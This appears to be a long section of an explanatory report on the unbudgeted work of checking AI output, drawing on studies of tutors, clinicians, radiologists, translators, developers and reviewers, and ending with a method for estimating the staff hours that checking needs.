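| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Welcome, but too infrequent |
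| Save for later | Let tutors set a chat aside | Eased the load a little for one tutor, who also used it to collect cases to discuss |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student about a problem | Made corrections more direct, but brought them little closer to students, who were anonymous and couldn't reply |
| AI behaviour change | Rewrote the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback | Tutors liked seeing an effect, but still doubted that their continuing feedback mattered |

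After the changes, ratings for mastery rose for every tutor but one. Ratings for connection with other people stayed the same or fell for all but one, even though tutors praised the sharing page in the workshop. Faas and colleagues suspect that having some contact made the tutors notice how little they had. Ratings for how tolerable the work was also fell, though this may be because it was the end of term and the tutors had their own courses to finish.

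Better software could not settle what the assistant ought to do. The researchers argue that somebody has to set that standard and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, whichever tutor opens the chat will decide. The caseworker faces a similar problem when deciding whether a draft to an angry tenant is firm or rude.

The study had only eight tutors, too few for any statistical test. Seven were men, and all worked on one course at one university. The six changes were introduced together, with no comparison group, so only the tutors' comments can indicate what effect each change had. Five chats a week is also a light duty, and the researchers expect that a higher quota would have made the work harder to tolerate. The study is better evidence of what can go wrong even when time is not the main problem, most of which an employer would have missed by measuring only hours.

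### What doctors and nurses expect

Healthcare has the most research on how working with AI affects staff, but some of it concerns systems that hospitals barely use yet. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 11 doctors and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The interviews were about agentic AI, which could book appointments, arrange referrals and manage a patient's discharge with little prompting.

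Both groups expected relief from paperwork, but they also expected to have to watch what the system did, catch its mistakes and handle cases it couldn't. One nurse said that the work "doesn't really go away. It just shifts." Mache and colleagues call the added duties "second-order workload", meaning work that comes from supervising a task instead of doing it.

The most striking worry was that staff would still be thinking about what the system was doing after they went home. Someone who writes discharge letters can finish the last one, but an agent keeps running after the shift ends. A nurse described this as never being "fully 'done' anymore". If staff did keep thinking about the system at home, a record of checking hours would miss some of the burden.

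These worries are mostly predictions. The interviews can't show how common they are, because participants chose to take part and the researchers had briefed them all on what agentic AI was. The interviews do suggest that hospitals should ask about recovery after work as well as workload during it.

Studies of today's simpler tools show more encouraging results, at least for AI scribes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 healthcare professionals. Clinicians reported less effort and less time pressure with AI scribes, and in a pooled analysis of three studies, the odds of burnout were about half what they had been.

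That is encouraging, but the clinicians were early adopters who had volunteered. The reviewers also calculated that results in a new setting could be expected to range from a fall of more than 90% in the odds of burnout to an almost fourfold rise. Results for AI that reads medical images or gives clinical advice were mixed, and some studies found a higher workload.

None of the 21 studies used a validated questionnaire to measure the burden of checking. They can show that doctors feel better overall with an AI scribe, but not how burdensome doctors find checking its notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of AI scribes in emergency departments, also found lower workload scores. It warns that clinicians may be replacing the work of writing with the work of spotting subtle errors and omissions, and recommends that future studies measure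 writing, editing and vigilance separately.

### Burnout among radiologists

Radiologists have worked with AI longer than people in most other professions. Can and Nawabi (2026) note in *Between automation and alienation* that about 80% of the AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are for radiology.

*Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China in 2023. Of those who regularly used AI to interpret images, 42.9% met the definition of burnout, compared with 37.3% of the rest. But the AI users also worked longer weeks, with a median of 45 hours against 40, and read more images a day. When Liu and colleagues weighted the groups to make them comparable, the gap shrank by more than half, to 40.9% against 38.6%.

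The difference of 2.3 percentage points is small, but it remained after the data were adjusted in several ways. Compared with radiologists who seldom or never used AI, regular users had 17% higher odds of burnout and constant users had 39% higher odds. This pattern could mean that AI contributes to burnout or, as the researchers acknowledge, that exhausted radiologists turn to AI for help.

A second Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, found the opposite, with less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) compared the two surveys and concluded that the evidence is too limited and contradictory to settle the matter. Both results could be true if AI is hard on people at first and easier once they have adapted, or if the radiologists who hated it had stopped using it.

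Neither result isolates the effect of checking, because the surveys measured how often or how long people had used AI. Parikh and Lexa describe one checking task that is easy to miss, which is that some radiologists who disagree with an AI finding now add a statement to their report explaining why. Each statement takes time and does little for the patient, and Parikh and Lexa think the practice breeds resentment. They don't say how often it happens.

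### Who is under the most strain?

The BCG survey found large differences between occupations. HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* lists the rates for 12 of them. Marketing had the highest rate at 25.9%, followed by human resources at 19.3%, operations at 17.9% and software engineering at 17.8%. Customer service, the closest group to our caseworker, was at 10.6%, and legal and compliance had the lowest rate at 5.6%.

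If the 12 groups were equal in size, each would have had about 124 people, and the marketing figure would have a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points. Marketing and legal work seem to differ, but the order of the groups in between is unreliable.

Theworkforward reports that Bedard explains the rate in marketing by saying quality there is more subjective, so people don't know when a piece of content is good enough. That fits Feigh's point that a checker has no obvious place to stop. It doesn't fully explain the low rate among lawyers, since legal drafting also involves plenty of judgement. Lawyers may be more used to checking other people's documents, or they may have used AI less.

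Only 8.6% of people in management or leadership reported brain fry, although middle managers at the workshops said they did much of the unrecorded work around AI. The survey may have grouped middle managers with executives, who can delegate the checking. Seniority may also matter less than how keenly a person uses the tools. Bedard told Axios that the researchers began the project after seeing the problem in people regarded as high performers.

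Among the Chinese radiologists, the link between constant AI use and burnout was about as strong in younger people as in older ones, with 53% higher odds for those under 40 and 48% higher odds for those over 40. Results for men and women followed no consistent pattern. The odds were 57% higher among those without a graduate degree, but the result for those with one was too uncertain to show whether there was a link.

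Attitudes to AI made more of a difference. Liu and colleagues grouped radiologists by their acceptance of AI, meaning how much they knew about it, trusted it and wanted to use it. Constant users had two and a half times the odds of burnout among radiologists with low acceptance, and 30% higher odds among those with high acceptance. Both estimates are rough, the first especially, but they fit the older research on extra work, in which people suffered more from duties they had not chosen. A reluctant radiologist who is required to work with AI all day may be under more strain than the rota shows.

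Burnout was also linked to workload. It was about 1.7 times as common among AI users with heavy workloads as among radiologists with lighter ones. The researchers found no clear sign that AI use and heavy workloads made each other's effects worse, which suggests that the two strains may simply add up.

Research on other groups contains more predictions than measurements. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* covers 216 sources on the dangers of AI to workers. Of these, 67 discuss how AI could widen inequalities in health and safety, including discrimination against women, but only 14 of the 67 are primary research. Of the 99 sources on stress and fatigue from intensified work, 52 are primary research. These counts measure how much has been written about each harm, not how serious it is.

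### Does pay follow the responsibility?

The same review found only four primary studies of underpaid, precarious or hidden work around AI, a category that includes people who do manual input and service tasks for AI systems. Better evidence comes from translation, where people were correcting machine output for a living long before chatbots.

Translators call this post-editing. The machine produces a draft and the translator corrects it, while remaining responsible for the final text. Agencies usually pay by the word, and they pay less for post-editing than for translation, often between half and three-quarters of the full rate. They reason that the machine has done part of the work. Whether this is fair depends on how much faster post-editing is, since

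hourly pay = rate per word × words per hour

In a 2010 experiment at the software company Autodesk, Mirko Plitt and François Masselot timed 12 translators over two days. Correcting machine translations, known as post-editing, raised their output by 74% on average, but individual gains ranged from 20% to 131%.

Suppose a translator earns 10p a word and translates 400 words an hour, or £40 an hour. If an agency offers 6p a word for post-editing, the translator has to work about 67% faster to earn the same amount. At the average gain of 74%, the translator edits 696 words an hour and earns £41.76. At the smallest gain, 20%, hourly earnings fall to £28.80, and at the largest, 131%, they rise to £55.44.

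So a lower rate per word isn't necessarily a pay cut, and on average this one wouldn't be. But the agency usually fixes the discount before anyone knows how much correcting the draft needs. If the draft is poor, the translator does the extra work unpaid. Agencies also price post-editing as a cheaper form of translation and add nothing for responsibility, although the translator must still answer for every sentence.

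In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members, and 43% of the translators who replied said that generative AI had reduced their income from translation. Members with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and the figure includes lost commissions as well as lower rates.

Most translators are freelancers, so a change in rates affects their income at once. An employer would find it much harder to cut the caseworker's salary just because a tool now drafts the letters. But raising the target from forty letters to sixty on the same salary cuts the pay per letter by a third. The caseworker is no worse off if checking is that much quicker. Otherwise, like the translator with the poor draft, the caseworker is paid less for the same work.

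There is little sign so far that employees are paid more for this work. Humlum and Vestergaard found new tasks in Danish workplaces but no effect on earnings. The accounting and consulting firm PwC reported in 2025 that jobs requiring AI skills paid 56% more than other jobs in the same occupation. That comparison comes from job advertisements, so it applies to people recruited for those skills. The caseworker has no new job offer to negotiate because she was already employed when the tool was introduced.

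Radiologists may face a problem similar to the translators'. Many US practices tie pay to the volume of work, using credits for each type of scan that don't fully reflect a case's complexity. Parikh and Lexa warn that if AI takes over the normal scans, radiologists will be left with the difficult ones and could earn less. This is a prediction, and a practice could prevent the loss of pay by changing the credits.

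## What happens when there is too little time to check?

The caseworker met the target of fifty letters by checking drafts over lunch. If the target rises again, the caseworker may have no spare time left and will read each draft more quickly. Managers are unlikely to notice, because the letters still go out with a sign-off and the output figures look good. Complaints about errors that a slower reading would have caught arrive weeks later.

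In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Pan and colleagues studied 86 AI agent systems in use and found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

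### Why rare errors slip through

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people do worse as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that on-the-loop oversight depends on vigilance that fades.

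Rare errors are still a problem, even though reading a draft is more active than watching a pointer and the caseworker can take a break. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper with simulations, argues that very accurate output can cost more to verify, because human inspectors miss a larger share of rare faults. It cites a related analysis by Bastani and Cachon, in which employers must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even well-motivated supervisors can check only a limited amount.

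A better tool can still let fewer errors through, even if people check its work less carefully. The surveyor in the earlier example had 20 faulty drafts in every 100, caught 80% of them and missed four. Suppose a new tool produces five faulty drafts in 100, and the surveyor, used to good drafts, now catches 60% of them. Two get through instead of four. The catch rate would have to fall to 20% before as many got through per 100 reports as with the old tool. But if the catch rate stays at 60% and the association doubles the number of reports because the tool is better, four get through again.

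*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways automation bias can affect a checker. People may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or accept a wrong output without evaluating it. The caseworker could miss a tenant's second complaint because it isn't in the draft, or approve a wrong repair date because it is worded confidently. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of medical research in which wrong advice from a computer made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

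### Confidence in the tool and in oneself

The *Occupational Medicine* editorial's idea of stewardship comes from a 2025 Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon study, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, which also looked at when people think critically about AI output. For the study, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work.

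Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, explain that Lee and colleagues measured three kinds of confidence. People reported less critical thinking when they were confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were confident in their own ability to do it or to evaluate the AI's output. General trust in generative AI made no significant difference.

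*Working Well with AI* expresses most concern about workers who doubt their own ability but trust the tool, since they may accept its output with little scrutiny. A new recruit who has never written a complaint letter unaided could easily be in this position.

Some workers in Lee's survey said they didn't think critically because they lacked time. One, who worked in sales, had a daily quota and feared losing the job, which left little time to think about what the AI had written. The caseworker's weekly target could have the same effect.

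The survey relied on people's own accounts of how critically they had thought and didn't test whether they caught errors. Confidence may also result from the task. Someone who asks AI to reword a short email may reasonably be confident in the tool and see little to think about.

### How people check in practice

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. They said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake and when the tool had done well before. One described becoming "more mindless" when rushed. Another said that when really busy, they might not even realise they were checking less. If that is common, managers will not learn much by asking staff whether they check properly.

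The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python, a programming language. Each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't detect. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 usable attempts. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. More skilled programmers did better, but even those who called themselves advanced fixed only 57% of the faults.

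In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did more to check the code than run the required tests, but their checks were often too general to help, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, which involved adding up a customer's charges, the faulty code ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not reveal the fault, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. In five attempts, people produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise what it meant.

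The caseworker does a general check by rereading a draft for sense and tone. Comparing the draft's dates with the repair file takes longer but is more likely to reveal an error. In the experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have been spent fixing the fault, so the gap overstates how much longer it took to find it.

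An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed its tests, but one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the finding is tentative.

The experiment didn't put people under time pressure, so the evidence about rushing comes only from the interviews. The tasks were also short and had no consequences outside the laboratory. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

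Professional developers use shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise software agents. The developers often judged an agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was right, although the code with hidden faults in *Looks Fine to Me* had also passed its tests. They also skimmed code and summaries for signs of trouble.

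When the work was unfamiliar, developers tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they couldn't judge Go well, so the review offered little protection against mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Agents produce a lot of code, and developers felt they had to review all of it again after each correction in case the agent had changed something else. One developer said following and critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Another still read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly what the code did.

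Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most had generous access to AI tools. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when developers were mostly giving agents small tasks. The interviews show which shortcuts people use, but not how many errors get through as a result.

### When drafts arrive faster than anyone can read them

A reviewer's workload also depends on how quickly other people can produce drafts. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, an article from May 2026, Tate and Yang report what managers and specialists said at an industry panel for business students in New Zealand. Someone with no expertise in a subject can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it.

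According to Tate and Yang, the writer used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and the reviewer about 20%, and AI has reversed those shares. The shares can reverse even if each report takes no longer to review. Suppose a report once took eight hours to write and two to review. If the writing now takes half an hour and the review still takes two hours, the reviewer's share has risen from 20% to 80%. The trouble is that the writer can now produce 16 reports in the eight hours that one used to take, and those need 32 hours of review.

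Tate and Yang report that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". Tate and Yang also fear a longer-term decline, in which overloaded experts resign and junior staff who trust AI more take over and approve its work quickly. Their opinion article is based on a panel discussion and contacts with organisations, so it can't show how often any of this happens. Their account does fit what He and colleagues found at a software company, where the load per reviewer doubled and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

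*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why checking may fall just when people need it most. In the model, a reviewer estimates the chance that a draft contains an error and checks only if that chance is high enough to justify the time. As the queue grows, each minute spent on one draft delays more of the others, so the chance of an error has to be higher before the reviewer will check.

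In one model, reviewers check any draft with at least an 11% chance of error. When risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens and the threshold rises to 33%, so a draft with a 25% chance of error, which reviewers would have checked before, now goes through unchecked. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from workplace data. They show that rubber-stamping can develop without anyone becoming careless, because each skipped check may look sensible to the person clearing the queue.

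### An experiment with a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues tested whether time pressure itself makes people rely more on AI, which interviews and models can't establish. In their experiment, 28 pathology staff, most of them experienced pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with help from an AI system. In each round, they worked on half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

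AI help made the estimates more accurate on average. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), a participant started on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing, and switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This rate was the same with and without the countdown.

Time pressure caused a small but statistically significant increase in reliance on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. At those averages, someone who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would give a final answer of about 30.8% under time pressure, compared with 29.6% without it.

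In the cases where the AI had misled people, their answers were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. But each group had only 19 such cases, and the errors varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance. Some people may also have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI, since estimates by eye tend to vary.

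The researchers note that a countdown is unlike a normal day in a laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases. They describe earlier findings as mixed, with time pressure increasing reliance on automation in some studies and reducing it in others. *Offloading Score* (2026), by contrast, refers to "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools and cites seven studies, one of them by Rosbach's group.

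More time doesn't guarantee better checking either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over decisions when more depended on them, yet they deferred to wrong AI advice more often, though this was only a trend. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An employer that gives the caseworker more time should therefore check whether the caseworker catches more errors.

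### Four conditions for effective oversight

Time is one of several things an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions. The table gives each condition and an example of how having no time set aside for checking could undermine it for the caseworker.

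| Condition | What the overseer needs | How unbudgeted checking can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does or what results from it | The caseworker may reject a draft but has no time to write another before the deadline |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it | The caseworker has no time to open the repair file, so a wrong date looks like a right one |
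| Self-control | The ability to pay attention, decide on an action and carry it out | After a day of similar drafts, the caseworker reads the words without taking them in |
| Fitting intentions | A genuine aim of reducing the risk | The target rewards letters sent, so the caseworker has a reason to hope that each draft is fine |

Time pressure probably affects the checker's knowledge first, because looking things up is the easiest step to skip. Sterz and colleagues say that it can undermine both knowledge and the power to intervene, although their example for power is an extreme case in which people have only a split second to override a system. The caseworker has longer than that, but permission to reject a draft is of limited use if rejecting it means missing the target.

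Self-control and intentions are more likely to weaken over months. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to both, which is a realistic concern because people report mental fatigue after a lot of AI oversight. They also describe "learned carelessness", which can develop when a system works well for a long time and people stop expecting errors. Conflicting roles can also affect intentions, as in their example of a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them.

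A duty with no time set aside for it can therefore undermine all four conditions, even for a capable and willing worker. Sterz and colleagues say training can help with each condition. Even so, a trained caseworker still needs time to open the file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) objects that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait". It warns that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, lacks the time to check or has no authority to stop the work.

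Sterz and colleagues derived the four conditions from an analysis of psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, and didn't test them in a workplace. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so a caseworker with ten minutes per letter may be effective enough for letters about routine repairs but not for one about an eviction.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. If so, an employer that gives a checker too little time weakens both the oversight and its own case for blaming the checker when an error gets through. Sterz and colleagues caution that their argument is about moral responsibility, and that legal definitions differ.

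### The moral crumple zone

Khan borrowed the term "moral crumple zone" from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), which compares the nearest human operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers first blamed human error. The operators did make serious mistakes, but other people had made those mistakes much more likely. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, and the instrument the operators relied on gave misleading readings. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the filter whose blockage started the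 accident.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the causes.

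In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Federal investigators reported two months later that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's automatic emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving.

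Events after Elish's article appeared largely support her concern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and a year later charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The investigators' final report found that the driver had been looking at her phone and named this as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching automation. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The company settled with the victim's family, but the driver was the only person a court convicted.

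The caseworker could face a much smaller version of this. If a tenant loses compensation because of a wrong letter, the association's records will show who signed it off but not that the caseworker had six minutes to read it.

### Do overseers feel responsible?

Elish is concerned with how other people assign blame, which may differ from how responsible the overseer feels. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied the overseer's sense of responsibility with 274 people who watched videos of a delivery drone and chose how to deal with ten emergencies. A simulated AI system let some participants choose from all six possible actions and limited the others to four, two or one. In the final emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose, and they then rated how responsible they felt.

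People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-action group also did best in the first nine emergencies, because the one action the system left them was always correct. All four groups rated the developer's responsibility similarly, so participants who felt less responsible didn't hold the developer more responsible.

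This partly supports Elish's distinction between control and blame, since people who had lost any real choice didn't feel responsible for the crash. If a manager or court blamed them anyway, they would be in a moral crumple zone. The more troubling result for workplaces is that people still felt responsible when they had only two options. The caseworker can always approve or reject a draft, so they may feel fully responsible for an error even when they had too little time to find it.

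That last step is an inference, because everyone in the experiment had the same seven seconds to choose, and nobody had a backlog or a manager. Faas and colleagues also measured how responsible people felt, not whom others would blame. Two of the researchers, Sterz and Langer, also worked on the four conditions, so both papers reflect the same view of responsibility. In *The Human-in-the-Loop Experience*, the Association for Business Psychology describes a related strain on overseers who have high responsibility but reduced control. Some practitioners informally call this strain "human-in-the-loop anxiety".

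### Should the person who signs answer for the work?

Many professionals would find this too forgiving. A client or patient usually can't check the work, so they rely on the person who signs it. If an engineer could blame the software for a faulty calculation, the signature would give the client little assurance. Accountability may also encourage care. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention, but add that people who must file a report after each override may override less often.

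Courts have largely taken this view of lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and a colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. Six of them didn't exist. The judge said lawyers may use AI but must make sure their filings are accurate, and ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. The lawyers had made things worse by standing by the cases after others questioned them.

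This is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on someone who had little control over the technology. The lawyers chose to use it, and checking that the six cases existed would not have taken long. The lawyer who signed could have done that or refused to sign.

The High Court in London considered the responsibility of more senior lawyers in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), after a junior barrister cited false cases in a housing dispute. She denied using AI, but the court rejected her explanation and referred her to her regulator. The judges also noted that she was very inexperienced and seemed to be working beyond her competence. They raised questions about who had supervised her and given her the work, and said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures to prevent misuse of AI.

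The argument that signers should answer for the work they sign depends on their having enough time to check it at the rate it arrives, being able to see the evidence behind it, and being able to hold it back without being punished for the delay. A senior lawyer often has this much control, but the caseworker usually can't turn work away, set the weekly target or charge the association for an extra hour of checking. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly argue that leaving final approval of a coding agent's work to the user doesn't establish meaningful responsibility if the user doesn't understand what they are approving.

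Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes and the association expects 50 letters a week, but the caseworker has only ten hours for checking. The caseworker can check 30 letters properly or give all 50 a 12-minute reading. A caseworker who skips the check to leave early is responsible for the consequences. But if the caseworker uses all ten hours well and an error still gets through, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the target. This fits Sterz and colleagues' account, in which an overseer and an employer can both be responsible for the same risk if both had the knowledge and power to reduce it.

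## How can an employer work out how many hours are needed?

A manager can estimate how many hours checking needs from a few numbers, which a team could collect in about a month. Those hours partly determine whether an employer can fairly blame a checker for a missed error.

The housing association would start by listing every AI output that somebody has to check, such as complaint letters, repair summaries and inspection reports. For each, it would record how many the tool produces in a week and who reads them, which may not be the person named in the procedure. SHRM's *AI Workload Creep*, a short definition from a US human resources body, mentions tasks that are easy to leave off the list, including checking sources, documenting changes and resolving problems the AI missed.

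The checkers would then time a sample of their checks. For each one, they would note whether the output needed a repair and how long the repair took. The manager can put the results into a formula:

weekly hours = items checked × (minutes per check + error share × minutes per repair) ÷ 60

Suppose a team of ten caseworkers checks 400 AI drafts a week, mostly short replies. A check takes 6 minutes on average, and 5% of drafts need a 20-minute repair. Repairs add an average of one minute per draft, so the weekly total is 400 × 7 ÷ 60, or 46.7 hours. This is more than one full-time post of 37 hours and averages a little under five hours per caseworker.

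Staff also take leave, fall ill and go on courses. If a full-time caseworker works 44 weeks of the year, the association needs about one and a half posts to cover 46.7 hours every week.

### How accurate does the estimate need to be?

If the team samples 100 drafts and finds five with errors, the true error share could plausibly be between 1.6% and 11.3%. The hours needed would only range from about 42 to 55, because most of the time goes on reading. A rough sample is therefore good enough for a first staffing estimate.

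Timing a rushed team is a more serious mistake, because it measures how long people spend on checks now, which can be far less than a proper check takes. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, for example, research attorneys review requests for judgment against people who haven't responded to a debt claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, in which they must verify more than a dozen legal requirements. Law students trained to apply written guidelines took 14.1 minutes.

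The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the court should have awarded less. The court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year. Reviewing them would take 2,000 hours at the attorneys' four minutes each, or 7,050 hours at the students' pace. The filings come from debt buyers, not an AI tool, and practised attorneys would probably be faster than students recording answers for research. But a manager who timed only the attorneys would have concluded that 2,000 hours was enough.

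Before timing the checks, the association should write down what a check includes, such as opening the repair file and comparing the dates. A second person could then recheck some of the letters to see what the timed checks missed.

It also helps if some of these people work without seeing the AI's answer. The UK's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute did this when evaluating an AI tool that sorts responses to public consultations. They compared the tool with human analysis in a blind test, and separately ran a live pilot where reviewers could see and amend its results. If people agree with a tool much more often when they can see its answer, they may be accepting the answer without checking it.

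### What does selective checking save?

The figure of 46.7 hours is based on staff checking everything. The University of Kent blog post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* warns that approving hundreds of low-risk recommendations soon becomes routine, so an organisation could "add considerable work and gain very little protection". *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) similarly argues that software teams should match the depth of review to the risk of each change, because having a person read every line limits the whole system to human reading speed.

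Suppose 100 of the 400 letters concern evictions, compensation or safety, and the association checks all of these but only a random 10% of the other 300. Staff then check 130 letters, which takes about 15.2 hours instead of 46.7. But 270 letters go out unchecked, and if 5% of them contain an error, that is 13 or 14 letters with errors a week.

The association has saved 31.5 hours and let through 13.5 more errors, so it saves 2 hours 20 minutes for each extra error. If a typical error in a low-risk letter takes longer than that to put right, in phone calls, apologies and wasted repair visits, checking everything saves time overall. Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, calls this figure the break-even defect cost in *Counting the Bandages* and recommends publishing it alongside any claim about time saved. The calculation assumes that checks catch every error. If they catch 80%, the figure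 rises to about 2 hours 50 minutes.

Selective checking works much better if the high-risk group contains most of the errors. If 14 of the week's 20 errors are in the 100 high-risk letters, only five or six errors go out unchecked. The work rises to 17.9 hours because staff find more errors to correct. The University of Kent's blog suggests asking what happens if the system is wrong, how easy the mistake would be to spot and correct, and who would be affected.

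The 10% sample also shows whether the low-risk letters are still low-risk, but slowly. If all 30 sampled letters are clean one week, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, the team needs about 300 clean checks in a row, or ten weeks of samples, and it should restart the count if the supplier changes the model. *The Verification Tax* (2026), a mathematical paper, concludes that "better models are harder to audit" after finding a similar problem in testing whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

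The best evidence for sorting work by risk comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to normal screening or screening with AI. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

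Screening with AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. It detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for normal screening, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 for normal screening. That difference could easily be due to chance, though AusDoc reported it as a 12% cut in its headline.

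The trial is strong evidence that an employer can reduce checking without losing quality. However, a radiologist still read every scan, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, which may explain some of the improvement. The association's plan is riskier because nobody would read most of the low-risk letters.

### Why reviewers need spare time

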